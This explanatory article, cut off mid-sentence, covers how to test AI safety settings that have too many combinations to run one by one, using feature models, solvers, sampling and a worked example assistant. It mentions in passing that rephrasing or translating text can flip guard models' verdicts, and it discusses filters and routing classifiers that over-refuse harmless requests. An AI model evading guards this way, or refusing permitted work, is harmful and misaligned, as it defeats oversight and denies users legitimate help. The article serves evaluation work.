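# Testing configurable AI safety policies when there are too many combinations to run

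## Safety settings and the number of combinations they create

A configurable AI safety policy is a set of rules about what an AI system may say or do, some of which a developer or customer can adjust. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on text to write responses to users' requests. A company that makes war games may want its assistant to describe a battle in detail, while a school will not. Retraining a model for every customer would cost too much, so providers offer one model with adjustable controls.

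Nine controls with a few settings each can produce tens of thousands of combinations, too many for any evaluator to test each one properly. Evaluators therefore have to support a claim about every combination a customer might deploy after running only a few of them.

A *setting* is one adjustable part of a safety policy, such as the threshold of a violence filter. Each setting has a finite number of possible *values*. A *configuration* consists of one value for every setting. A *constraint* is a rule that forbids some combinations of values. A *valid configuration* satisfies every constraint, so a customer may deploy it.

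### Where the settings sit

The most direct place for a safety setting is the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before the user's request. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* reports that well-written instructions often work better than filters at producing safe outputs, but warns that a model may not follow them. Because a system prompt is free text, its options can be counted only when the developer offers a fixed set, such as one prompt for children and another for adults.

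A written policy can also shape the model during training. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of intended values and behaviour that customers cannot edit. In a research study, *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to follow whatever safety policy the system prompt contains.

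Filters are the easiest settings to count. Google's *Safety settings* lists five that developers can adjust when their programs call Google's models through the Gemini API: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get past the filters). Each filter can be off or block content whose probability of being harmful is high, medium or above, or low or above. Five filters with four options each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Some protections, such as those for child safety, are always on.

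Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers more settings in Bedrock Guardrails, a service that checks the text going into and coming out of a model. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* lists filters for sexual content, violence, hate, insults, misconduct and prompt attacks. Each filter has one strength for the user's prompt and another for the model's response, and each strength can be none, low, medium or high. Even without the prompt attack filter, the other five have ten strength settings, which allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a "low" filter blocks only what the classifier rates harmful with high confidence, while a "high" filter also blocks low-confidence cases. AWS also offers banned topics, word lists and filters for personal information, which increase the number of combinations further.

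The difference between filters and system prompts matters for testing. A system prompt changes what the model writes. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes its filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour. When one of these filters blocks a response, it empties the response and gives the model no feedback.

Routing sends some requests to a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. If they flag a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. It offered the same underlying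 model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of approved users under the name Claude Mythos 5. The later *Claude Fable 5.2* still routes many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models.

Developers can configure this routing. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists three choices: let the refusal stand, let Anthropic pick the fallback model, or name up to three models to try in order. Once a conversation has fallen back, its later turns can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lets users set the list of fallback models in its evaluation software. Two evaluators could therefore both publish a score for "Fable 5" even though Opus 4.8 produced some of the responses in one evaluation.

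Tool access settings control whether the model can, for example, search the web or run code. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets customers scan for harmful content at four points: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. An agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) can have its own controls, which fully override those on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent has violence detection on its input and output but not on its tool calls or responses. Violent content then passes to and from the tools unscanned, regardless of the underlying model's settings.

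A setting marketed as a way to save money can also affect safety. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, which control how much text the model generates while thinking, using tools and answering. At lower effort, the model makes fewer and terser tool calls. Anthropic warns that low effort makes Claude Haiku 5.5 more likely to skip a check when it works from a long agent prompt.

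### An example assistant with 18,720 valid configurations

Consider an invented assistant whose settings resemble the ones above, but with a shorter menu.

| Setting | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Five harm filters: harassment, hate speech, sexual content, violence, dangerous instructions | off, block few, block some, block most | 4 each |
| Audience tier | minors, adults, verified professionals | 3 |
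| Tools | off, on | 2 |
| Output classifier | off, on | 2 |
| Reasoning effort | low, medium, high | 3 |

The audience tier selects one of three system prompts. Each harm filter scores the finished response for one kind of harm and blocks it if the score reaches the threshold. The output classifier is a second model that reads the whole finished response and accepts or blocks it. All nine settings stay fixed during a conversation. This matches the Gemini filters in Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings*, which keep their configuration for the life of the model instance the app creates. This is a simplification for some other products. For example, Anthropic lets developers change effort during a conversation on several models.

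Without constraints, the count is

4⁵ × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 1,024 × 36 = 36,864 configurations.

The operator then adds two constraints. In the minors tier, every harm filter must be set to one of its two strictest levels, "block some" or "block most". Tools may be on only if the output classifier is also on, because tools bring in text that the operator did not write. Real products have similar constraints. For example, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a developer turns thinking off at either of the two highest effort levels.

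The first constraint concerns only the filters and the audience tier, and the second only tools and the classifier, so it is possible to count the two groups separately and multiply:

- **Filters and audience tier.** Adults have 4⁵ = 1,024 filter combinations and so do professionals. Minors have 2⁵ = 32. The total is 2,080.
- **Tools and classifier.** Of the four combinations, the constraint removes one (tools on, classifier off), which leaves 3.
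- **Reasoning effort.** All 3 levels remain available.

That gives 2,080 × 3 × 3 = 18,720 valid configurations. The constraints remove nearly half of the original total, but this is still too many to test one by one. At 1,000 requests per configuration, there would be 18.72 million responses to grade. Adding one unconstrained on/off setting would double that number.

### Failures, faults and interactions

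A *failure* is one observed instance of wrong behaviour. It is either *harmful compliance*, where the system lets a harmful response through, or *over-refusal*, where it refuses a legitimate request. The *grader* is the person, rule or other model that judges whether a response is a failure. Evaluators have to look for both kinds, since an assistant could avoid all harmful compliance by refusing every request.

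A *fault* is the underlying cause of failures. A September 2026 tutorial from the software company Red Hat uses NeMo Guardrails, an open-source filtering tool, to block any prompt that matches one of a list of text patterns. One pattern is "enter .* mode", where ".*" stands for any text. When the tutorial's author, Rob Geada, asked for help entering recovery mode on a laptop, the filter blocked his request. The overly broad pattern is the fault, and the blocked request is a failure it caused. The same pattern would block a question about how to enter airplane mode. NeMo Guardrails lets a business keep a separate configuration for each department, so if several departments copied the list, one fault would cause failures in all of their configurations.

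An *interaction* is an effect that appears only when particular values of two or more settings occur together. The filters in Google Cloud provide a small one. Customers there choose a threshold and also a method. The probability method looks only at how likely the content is to be harmful. The severity method also looks at how bad the harm would be, and blocks if either score reaches the threshold. Now take a harmless response that scores "negligible" for the probability of hate speech and "low" for its severity. Under Google Cloud's rules, the filter treats it like this:

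| Threshold | Probability method | Severity method |
|---|---|---|
| Block medium and above | allowed | allowed |
| Block low and above | allowed | blocked |

The over-refusal occurs only when the stricter threshold and the severity method are used together. A tester who started in the top left cell and changed one setting at a time, resetting each before changing the other, would miss it.

### Three claims about safety

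A language model can answer the same request well on one occasion and badly on another, so the useful measure for a configuration is its *failure rate*: the probability that it fails on a request drawn from a stated set of requests. Suppose the evaluator calls a configuration safe if its failure rate is at most 1%. "We tested the assistant and it is safe" could then mean any of these:

1. **The average configuration is safe.** The mean failure rate across the valid configurations is at most 1%.
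2. **Most configurations are safe.** Some stated share of them, say 95%, have failure rates of at most 1%.
3. **Every configuration is safe.** All 18,720 have failure rates of at most 1%.

People easily confuse these claims, which can differ greatly. For example, if the 18,432 configurations for adults and professionals each fail on 0.1% of requests and the 288 configurations for minors each fail on 20%, the mean failure rate is about 0.4%, and 98.5% of the configurations are safe. Both of the weaker claims are then true, even though the assistant fails on one in five requests under every configuration for minors.

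A claim about most configurations doesn't imply the claim about the average either. If 5% of configurations failed on half of all requests and the rest never failed, the mean failure rate would be 2.5%, well over the limit. Only the claim about every configuration implies the other two. It is also the one that matters to a customer, who deploys one particular configuration and benefits little from the quality of the others.

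Testing only the default configuration, however thoroughly, supports none of the three claims. The default is one configuration out of 18,720, and the provider picked it deliberately, so it can't be treated as a random sample. In the example where children are badly protected, a default from the adult tier would pass with a failure rate of 0.1%, and it would still pass if the other 18,719 configurations were all terrible.

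Weighting the average by use is a partial exception, because configurations with more traffic count for more and many customers probably never change the default settings. But suppose the default carries 90% of the traffic and fails on 0.1% of requests. If nothing is known about the other 10%, the weighted average failure rate could be anywhere from 0.09% to 10.09%. The default would need more than 99% of the traffic to guarantee an average under 1%, and the evaluator would need the usage figures to prove it.

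Testing the default settings can also reveal very little. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, Google leaves the adjustable filters off unless the developer sets them. A test of that default never runs those filters, so it can't show whether one of them blocks harmless questions or misses content it should catch. Defaults can also change between models. Anthropic set the default effort to medium for Claude Opus 5.5, after using high for earlier Opus models. A developer who never specified an effort level and moved to the newer model would be running a different configuration from the one they had tested.

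Testing a random sample of valid configurations can support a claim about the average or about most of them. A claim about every configuration requires a reason to think that the untested ones behave like the tested ones. One attempt to provide that reason is to test a covering array, a list of configurations chosen so that every small combination of values appears at least once.

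## Describing which configurations are allowed

Before an evaluator can claim anything about every configuration, someone has to specify exactly which ones a customer may deploy. Software engineers have had a standard notation for this, the *feature model*, since 1990. It comes from product-line engineering, the practice of building a family of related products from shared parts.

A feature model arranges the options of the product line, known as features, in a tree. *Variability-Aware Machine Learning Model Selection* (Tavares, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) uses a car as an example. The body and engine are *mandatory*, a music player is *optional*, and electric and petrol power are *alternatives*, of which each car has exactly one. If features form an *or* group, the buyer must pick at least one of them. *Cross-tree constraints* are rules that link different branches. For example, an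 electric window opener requires an electric car.

In the example assistant, each of the nine settings is a mandatory feature, and its values are alternatives beneath it. The operator's two constraints connect different branches of the tree, one linking the audience tier to the harm filters and the other linking tools to the output classifier.

Many early tools accepted only two kinds of cross-tree constraint, "A requires B" and "A excludes B". Batory (2005), in *Feature Models, Grammars, and Propositional Formulas*, found this too simplistic because several combinations of features may meet the same need. For example, an operator might want to allow tools if either the output classifier is on or the violence filter is at its strictest level. Batory therefore turned the whole feature model into a logical formula, to which a designer can add any other formula as a constraint.

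### The example assistant as a formula

The formula uses true-or-false variables. Each value of a filter, of the audience tier and of reasoning effort gets its own variable, while tools and the output classifier get one each (true for on, false for off). That makes 5 × 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 28 variables. The formula requires exactly one true variable for each filter, one for the tier and one for effort.

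The operator's two constraints then become:

minors → (some₁ ∨ most₁) ∧ (some₂ ∨ most₂) ∧ (some₃ ∨ most₃) ∧ (some₄ ∨ most₄) ∧ (some₅ ∨ most₅)

tools → classifier

The arrow means "implies", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The subscripts number the five filters, so "some₄" is true when the fourth filter is set to "block some". An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. In the adult tier, "minors" is false, so the first constraint holds for any filter settings.

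Joining all of these requirements with "and" gives one formula. There are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways to assign true or false to the 28 variables. Exactly 18,720 of them make the formula true, one for each valid configuration.

### What a solver can find

A *SAT solver* is a program that finds an assignment that makes a formula true, or proves that none exists. It can therefore determine whether a product line has any valid configuration. The example assistant has a valid configuration with adults, low effort and everything else off. The title of *SAT-based Analysis of Large Real-world Feature Models is Easy* (2015) suggests that solvers can also handle much larger models.

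A solver can also detect a *dead* value, one that no valid configuration contains. The usual check, described in *Anomaly detection in Context-aware Feature Models* (2020), is to add the value to the formula as a requirement and see whether a solution remains. Suppose the operator requires tools to be on for the minors tier so children can look things up. A colleague then adds a rule that the output classifier must be off for minors, to reduce over-refusals. Each rule sounds reasonable, but tools require the classifier, so no valid configuration includes the minors tier any more. The adult tiers still work, so a quick look at the product might not reveal the problem.

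Batory used solvers to debug feature models in a similar way. The designer lists combinations that should be possible and others that should be impossible, and the solver checks each one. An operator could use this method to confirm that no valid configuration serves minors with the violence filter off. The proof would cover all 18,720 configurations, but it wouldn't show that the filter works.

Other programs count solutions. Sundermann, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting d-DNNFs for Repetitive Counting Queries on Feature Models*, give the example of a simple PC with seven valid configurations. Five include the FAT32 file system and two include NTFS, so it may make sense to fix an error in FAT32 first. The same can be done for the assistant:

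| Required values | Valid configurations |
|---|---|
| None | 18,720 |
| Tools on | 6,240 |
| Violence filter off | 4,608 |
| Tools on and violence filter off | 1,536 |
| Minors tier | 288 |

A fault that occurs only when tools are enabled and the violence filter is disabled can cause failures in at most 1,536 configurations. These counts alone are a poor guide to importance. The minors tier, for example, has the fewest configurations in the table but could easily have the most vulnerable users.

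A simple program could list all 18,720 configurations in a moment, so the assistant doesn't really need a specialised counter, though large industrial models do. Sundermann and colleagues translate the formula once and reuse the result for every count, which was up to 8,300 times faster than starting again each time.

The remaining task is to draw configurations uniformly at random, so that each valid one has the same chance. Picking one setting at a time doesn't achieve this. If an evaluator starts by picking an audience tier with equal odds, a third of the sample will come from the minors tier, which contains only 1.5% of the valid configurations. The evaluator can instead pick from all 36,864 combinations and discard the invalid ones. This works here because about half are valid, but for a system as heavily constrained as the Linux kernel, almost every draw would be invalid.

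A sampling program called Smarch avoids this waste by counting the valid configurations before it chooses one. For the assistant, it would first count 288 for minors, 9,216 for adults and 9,216 for professionals. It would then draw a whole number from 1 to 18,720. A number up to 288 would select minors, the next 9,216 numbers would select adults, and the rest would select professionals. It would then do the same for the next setting, counting only the configurations that remain.

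In practice, samplers are less reliable than their theory suggests. In *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) ran five statistical tests on seven samplers, using 195 formulas. Only UniGen3 passed all five tests, and Smarch passed one. In a test where a uniform sampler should produce about ten repeated configurations, CMSGen averaged more than 77,000. Even if an algorithm has a mathematical guarantee, the program that implements it can have bugs. An evaluator who uses a biased sampler to estimate what share of configurations is safe may get the wrong share. With only 18,720 configurations, it is safer to number the full list and pick numbers at random.

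Even a perfectly uniform sample of 100 configurations has about a 21% chance of including none from the minors tier, so an evaluator who cares about children should draw a separate sample from that tier.

### Modelling the settings of a language model

*Pimp My LLM* (Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy, 2026) applies these methods to Hugging Face Transformers, an open-source library for running language models. It models the settings that control how a language model generates text, such as *temperature*, which sets how random the choice of words is. The resulting feature model has 96 features and about 9.37 trillion valid configurations.

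The researchers tested 254 of the configurations, or about one in 37 billion. Two algorithms, YASA and ICPL, produced lists of 77 and 81 configurations designed to cover every allowed pair of features. They drew another 96 at random for comparison. They ran every configuration ten times on 164 Python programming problems with each of three small coding models, which came to about 1.25 million prompts. For each run they measured energy use, response time and the share of problems that the model solved on its first attempt.

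They then trained a statistical model on 80% of the data and used it to predict the other 20%. With all three samples combined, the model explained 95% of the variation in energy use, 94% in response time and 99% in the share of problems solved. For energy use, it explained 74% of the variation with ICPL's list alone and 94% with YASA's list alone, even though both algorithms aim to cover the same pairs.

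This is a very good result for such a tiny sample, but I would not be quick to carry it over to safety.

The configurations in the 20% came from the same three samples as the rest, so the check provides little evidence about unusual configurations. The predicted share of problems solved was also off by about one percentage point on average. An error of this size hardly matters when comparing coding performance, but it is as large as the 1% failure rate that the example evaluator allows.

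About 3% of the generated configurations failed to run, although the researchers had looked for constraints in the documentation, the source code and their own trials. A missing constraint wastes some tests. Forbidding a combination that the product allows is worse for a safety evaluator, because no test drawn from the feature model will include that combination.

Larger AI systems can have feature models too. *GEAR* (Sanwouo, Zine and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature model for teams of AI agents. The model has 53 features and about 240 million valid configurations. The paper's tool rejects contradictory choices, such as telling the same group of agents to run both in parallel and in a loop.

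### Thresholds and written policies

A feature model needs a finite list of values for each setting, and some safety settings don't have one. For example, the guard model in *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which labels text as safe or unsafe, also produces a confidence score, and an operator could set a threshold anywhere on such a scale. To include the threshold in a feature model, the evaluator has to divide the scale into a few levels. Zine and colleagues acknowledge that doing this to their own numerical settings may have hidden finer effects.

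If a filter only accepts or blocks finished responses, testing it at two thresholds limits how much its miss rate can vary between them. Suppose it blocks every response whose harm score reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold can only let more responses through, so if the filter misses 2% of a set of harmful responses at 0.5 and 6% at 0.7, it must miss between 2% and 6% of that set at 0.6. Tests at two temperatures don't set similar limits, because changing the temperature changes the responses themselves. The simplest solution is to offer customers only the levels that the evaluator modelled, as Google does with its filters.

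Allowed configurations are harder to describe when customers write their own policies, because nobody can list every policy they might write. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to judge an agent's actions under whatever policy the user supplies, so the same action can be acceptable under one policy and a violation under another. *LPG* (2026) describes a guard with the same flexibility.

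Grouping policies by meaning doesn't fully solve this, since two wordings of the same rule may have different effects. *Text2NGAC* (2026) presents a system that turns written access rules into a form that software can enforce. The system's accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points when the rules were reworded without changing their meaning. The test had only 38 cases, so the true drop could be anything from zero to about 20 points.

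An operator can get a finite list back by having customers assemble policies from approved passages. *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (2026) uses a feature model to build prompts from ready-made snippets, though for the unrelated task of naming concepts. Customers lose some freedom, but the evaluator knows every policy they can deploy. If customers can write anything, a claim about "every configuration" can cover only the policies on the evaluator's list.

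### Settings or test inputs

Some variables that affect safety do not appear on any settings page. For example, a change in the model version can alter the assistant's behaviour under all 18,720 configurations.

The language of a request may also affect whether a model responds safely. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, but 35 of its 375 responses were unsafe when the requests were in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small automated grader judged the responses, so some of the labels may be wrong.

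Guard models can have the same weakness. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards by translating users' requests but leaving the agent's actions unchanged. Many of the guards changed some verdicts, though the strongest barely changed. Among those that did change, the effect was larger when they could block only at the maximum score. Language and threshold can therefore interact, just as two declared settings can.

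Conversation length also matters. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that a firm refusal in the first turn poorly predicted the safety of the whole conversation. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) studied truthfulness instead of safety and found weaknesses that appeared only over several turns.

The evaluator has to decide whether to treat each of these variables as a setting or as part of the test input. Suppose the evaluator sorts user requests into 50 topics and makes topic a tenth setting. There are now 936,000 valid configurations, and a test list that covers every pair of values must pair every topic with every level of every filter. This might reveal that the strictest violence filter blocks questions about surgery. But the list may include only one surgery question at that level, and if the assistant answers it well, the evaluator still doesn't know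 the failure rate. Another wording might fail. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) shows that rephrasing a response without changing its meaning can flip a guard model's verdict on it.

Now suppose that requests are treated as test input, and the evaluator runs the same 1,000 requests under each chosen configuration. "We covered every pair" then refers only to pairs among the nine settings. Each tested configuration's failure rate is an average over topics. If all 50 topics are equally common and the assistant fails on 40% of surgery questions and nothing else, its failure rate is 0.8%. That is within the 1% limit, even though surgeons would find the assistant close to useless.

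A sensible way to separate configuration settings from test input is by who controls them. The operator fixes the nine settings before a conversation starts, while the user chooses the request, its language and how long to keep talking. For the example assistant, the user's choices are test input, and the model version stays fixed throughout the evaluation. Any claim about all 18,720 configurations then applies to one version of the model and one stated mix of requests. If a tenth of those requests are in Swahili, the evaluator should report the Swahili failure rate separately.

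## Analysing every configuration at once

Proofs about the menu of settings can't rule out bugs in the program that applies them. Software engineers have therefore extended the solver's logic to the program itself, so that one analysis can cover every configuration. This works for the code around a language model, but not for the text the model writes. For the example assistant, analysing the code this way cuts the number of cases to run from 18,720 to 18.

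### Three ways to check a small program

*A Classification and Survey of Analysis Strategies for Software Product Lines* (Thüm, Apel and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the main strategies with a tiny program that stores objects. Each version has either a single-object store or a multi-object store. Access control is optional, and lets a user seal the store so that nobody can read or change its contents. One of the four valid configurations has a fault. Access control guards the commands for reading one object and for adding one, but not readAll, a command in the multi-object store that returns everything. In the configuration that combines the multi-object store with access control, anyone can therefore read a sealed store.

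*Product-based analysis* builds each configuration and checks it separately. In this example, it takes four checks and finds the fault. It needs no special tools, but the work grows quickly as options are added. A program with 33 independent on/off options has more configurations than there are people on Earth, and checking them all at one second each would take over 272 years.

Testing every configuration can be feasible for a product about the size of the example assistant. In *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017), Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues tested all 26,257 configurations of JHipster, a program that generates web applications. The tests took 4,376 hours of computing time, spread over 80 machines and four nights, after eight person-months of work on the test infrastructure. Over a third of the configurations failed, mostly because of six interactions. JHipster's developers routinely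 tested 12 configurations, but those tests had not revealed any of the six. A JHipster configuration either builds and runs or doesn't, whereas an AI evaluator needs many requests per configuration to measure a failure rate.

*Feature-based analysis* checks each feature's code by itself. Access control passes because every command it contains respects the seal. The multi-object store also passes because its code doesn't involve seals. The fault exists only when the two are combined, so this strategy misses it. Feature-based analysis is reliable only for properties that combining features can't break, such as whether the code follows the programming language's grammar.

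*Family-based analysis* checks all the code in one pass, treating each option as an unknown, like x in algebra. The result holds for every valid configuration, so nobody has to build them one by one.

### Presence conditions

To cover every configuration at once, an analysis needs to track which configurations contain each piece of code. The *presence condition* of a piece of code is a formula that is true for exactly the configurations that contain it. In the object store, the presence condition of readAll is "multi-object store", and the code that checks the seal has the presence condition "access control".

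Suppose a developer repairs the leak by adding a guarded version of readAll to access control. If the store isn't sealed, the guarded version calls the original. An ordinary type checker, which looks for mistakes such as calls to commands that don't exist, would examine one configuration at a time. A *variability-aware* type checker gives a solver this formula to prove instead:

valid → (access control → multi-object store)

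"Valid" stands for the constraints of the feature model. The formula means that every valid configuration containing the call also contains the command it calls. The solver finds a counterexample in the single-object store with access control, which has no original readAll, so the developer's repair to one configuration has broken another. The checker needs one such proof per call, however many configurations there are.

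This works on very large programs. Thüm and colleagues report that one search of the Linux kernel found 1,776 defects in 15 minutes. The search looked for pointless conditions, such as those around code that no configuration can include. For sampling, by contrast, *Strategies for Analyzing Configurable Systems* reports that even calculating a meaningful set of Linux configurations to test was a great obstacle.

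### Following the program's behaviour

A type checker would not have found the original leak, because readAll exists and runs without error. Finding the leak requires a *model checker*, a program that explores the states a system can reach and looks for violations of a stated rule. *Model Checking Lots of Systems* (Classen, Heymans and colleagues, 2010) adapted this method to whole product lines with *featured transition systems*. These are diagrams of states and the steps between them, with each step labelled with the features it requires.

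One example is a vending machine with 12 valid configurations. It sells soda, tea or both, and it may also offer free drinks or let buyers cancel. In the version of the diagram in *A Decade of Featured Transition Systems* (Cordy, Devroey and colleagues, 2019), the "pay" step has the condition "not free drinks" and the "tea" step has the condition "tea". The rule to check is that nobody gets tea without paying. The model checker follows each path and joins the conditions along it with "and". One path goes from "free" to "tea" to "serve tea", which gives the condition "free drinks and tea". The checker therefore reports that the 4 configurations with both features break the rule.

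The method saves time by exploring steps shared by several configurations just once, and separating the configurations only where their behaviour differs. Classen and colleagues tested it on a controller for a mine's water pump. The controller had 64 configurations, and the method was on average 3.5 times, and at most 7 times, faster than checking each one separately.

### Skipping settings that a test never reads

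A tester can get some of the same benefit by running the program normally and recording which settings it reads. Kim, Marinov and colleagues (2013) do this in *SPLat*. Their first example is a notepad program with an optional toolbar, menu bar and word counter. Every version needs a toolbar or a menu bar, so six of the eight combinations are valid. The test creates a toolbar and types some text.

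1. SPLat runs the test with the toolbar off. The program reads the toolbar setting and nothing else, so this run also gives the result for the other valid configuration without a toolbar.
2. SPLat turns the toolbar on. Now the program also reads the word counter setting, which is off. The menu bar makes no difference, so this run covers two configurations.
3. SPLat turns the word counter on, which covers the last two.

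Three runs therefore cover all six configurations. The time saved depends heavily on the test. On a larger version of the notepad program with 144 valid configurations, one test needed two runs and took about 3 seconds, while running all 144 took 136 seconds. Another test read so many settings that SPLat had to run all 144. Kim and colleagues also tried SPLat on the code behind Groupon's shopping website, which has over 170 on/off settings. No test read more than 43 of them, and about 17,000 of the 19,700 tests needed no more than 16 runs. The rest hit the researchers' limit of 16 runs.

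SPLat requires that the same input and settings always lead to the same steps, with a full reset between runs. A language model whose output is partly random doesn't meet the first requirement. It also processes its whole system prompt on every request, so SPLat would always count the audience tier as "read", even when it didn't affect the answer.

### How whole-family analysis compares with sampling

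*Strategies for Product-Line Verification* (Apel, von Rhein and colleagues, 2013) compared family-based model checking with sampling on six small product lines, three of them in two programming languages. The family-based method took 73% less time on average than checking every configuration individually. Samples that covered every pair of features saved 60%, and samples that covered every group of three saved 36%. Samples that covered only single features saved 75% but missed most of the defective configurations.

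The results were especially clear for the mine pump controller, where 20 of the 64 configurations were defective under one rule. In the C version, pairwise sampling covered 21 configurations in 31 seconds and found 6 of the defective ones. The family-based method found all 20 in about 3 seconds.

This comparison is a little unfair to sampling. One fault can make many configurations defective, so a tester who finds 6 of the 20 may be able to repair the rest with the same correction. The pairwise samples were also weaker than they could have been, because they only had to include each pair of features switched on together, not one on and the other off. The family-based method was sometimes slower, too. On a source code analysis tool with 200 configurations, it took 27 seconds to check one rule, compared with about 8 for the pairwise sample. But it can prove that the configurations outside a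 sample are correct, which sampling can't do.

Presence conditions can also improve the samples themselves. Krieter, Thüm and colleagues (2022), in *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems*, give an example from BusyBox, a collection of command-line tools. They edited the file transfer code so that a debugging line used a variable that exists only when the block size option is on. The edit causes a fault when debugging is on and block size is off, but only if the program includes the surrounding block of code. That requires the file transfer client and at least one of uploading and downloading to be on, so the fault needs four settings to have the right values. One pairwise sample included debugging on with block size off, but the client was off in that configuration, so the faulty code wasn't there.

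Krieter and colleagues instead cover pairs of code blocks, so that for any two blocks, every possible combination of present and absent appears in at least one configuration. They compared this with covering pairs of settings, using 52 known faults from 21 open-source programs. Pairs of blocks covered 51 of the faults, and pairs of settings covered 47. But the block samples were about four times larger (66 configurations on average against 17), which could explain much of the difference. On six other systems that had feature models, the block samples were about a quarter smaller on average. The researchers checked only whether a sample contained each faulty combination, and didn't test whether running it would reveal the fault.

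### Which parts of an AI system allow this

Much of an AI product is ordinary code that determines which policy takes precedence, which model receives a request, and whether a score reaches a threshold. Engineers can check this code for every configuration.

Suppose the operator of the example assistant adds an override that skips the violence filter when a verified professional has tools on, so that doctors can look up injuries. Some professional customers had chosen "block most" for that filter. The operator can state the intended rule as "if the violence filter is at 'block most', the program applies that threshold to every response". A solver then finds that the rule fails for verified professionals with tools on and the violence filter at "block most". The other four filters and reasoning effort can take any values, so the override breaks the rule in 4⁴ × 3 = 768 configurations. The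 fault involves three settings but only two blocks of code, the override and the "block most" threshold, so a sample that covers pairs of blocks would also include it.

The model itself is much harder to analyse in this way. A neural network could in principle be written out as a formula, but no part of it has the presence condition "minors". The tier reaches the model as words in a system prompt, and those words can affect everything the model writes afterwards. The solver would also need a formal definition of a harmful response, and nobody has one that matches human judgment. Evaluators therefore have to run the model and examine its responses.

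### From 18,720 configurations to 18

In the example assistant, the five filters and the output classifier only accept or block the finished response. Only the audience tier, tools and reasoning effort can change what the model writes. A *generation condition* is one combination of these three settings, and there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 of them. The constraints rule out none of the 18, because the operator can always turn the output classifier on.

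This means that an evaluator can collect the responses first and apply the filters afterwards:

1. Run the same 1,000 requests under each generation condition, with all blocking disabled. This gives 18,000 responses.
2. Have the grader label each response as harmful or not, and note where the model itself refused a legitimate request.
3. Run the five filters and the classifier on every response, and store the five scores and the classifier's verdict.
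4. For any configuration, look up the responses for its generation condition and calculate which ones its filters and classifier would have blocked.

The stored results determine the outcome of each request under all 18,720 configurations. For example, the condition with adults, tools off and medium effort covers 2,048 configurations, because each of the 1,024 filter combinations can have the classifier on or off. The grader judges 18,000 responses instead of the 18.72 million that testing each configuration separately would have produced. Each failure rate is still an estimate from 1,000 requests, so it has sampling error.

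The evaluator needs to see the responses before any filter blocks them, and an outside customer might not have that access. Google Cloud's filters, for instance, remove the text of a blocked response, which leaves nothing to grade.

The example below applies the calculation to two stored responses to legitimate requests from adults. Suppose "block few" blocks responses with violence scores of 0.9 or more, "block some" 0.6 or more, and "block most" 0.3 or more. The other filters and the classifier are off.

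| Stored response | Violence score | Off | Block few | Block some | Block most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: explains how to treat a stab wound | 0.7 | correct | correct | over-refusal | over-refusal |
| Harmful: encourages the user to start a fight | 0.5 | harmful compliance | harmful compliance | harmful compliance | blocked |

In the bottom right cell, the filter stops the harmful text, but the result is still an over-refusal because the request was legitimate. No threshold would have produced a good outcome for this response.

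### The loosest and strictest filters

An evaluator who only wants to know the worst case can look at even fewer configurations. Take any finished response, and compare two configurations in the same generation condition, one at least as strict as the other on every filter and on the classifier. If the looser configuration blocks the response, the stricter one must block it too. Two things follow:

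- Every harmful response that gets past the stricter configuration also gets past the looser one. The rate of harmful compliance is therefore highest with the loosest permitted filters.
- Every legitimate request that goes unanswered under the looser configuration also goes unanswered under the stricter one. The rate of over-refusal is therefore highest with the strictest filters.

This is true of each response, whatever the model writes, so it is also true of the averages. The argument relies on *monotonicity*, meaning that making the filters stricter can move each rate in only one direction. Thüm and colleagues describe a similar idea in ordinary software, where engineers can skip some checks after adding a "conservative" feature that never removes existing behaviour.

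For adults and professionals, the loosest configuration has every filter off, and the classifier off unless tools are on. For minors, the loosest configuration has every filter at "block some", with the same rule for the classifier. The strictest configuration has every filter at "block most" and the classifier on in every condition. That makes 18 loosest and 18 strictest configurations, or 36 in total. The shortcut is most useful when a filter's output is only "allowed" or "blocked", without a score, because the evaluator then needs to run it at just two levels.

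It also shows how much the claim about every configuration depends on the model. In six of the conditions (adults or professionals, tools off, at any effort level), the loosest configuration has no working filter or classifier. If the model alone complies harmfully with 3% of requests there, the claim that every configuration stays within 1% is false, however good the filters are. The operator would have to improve the model or forbid those configurations.

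There is a catch when the limit applies to both kinds of failure together. Look again at the table. With the filter off there is one failure, and at "block most" both requests go unanswered, so there are two. Now suppose the second request had been an illegitimate one, from a user looking for encouragement to start a fight. Blocking it would be correct. There would be one failure with the filter off, two at "block some" and one at "block most", so the middle setting would be worse than either extreme. The most that the evaluator can conclude from the extremes is

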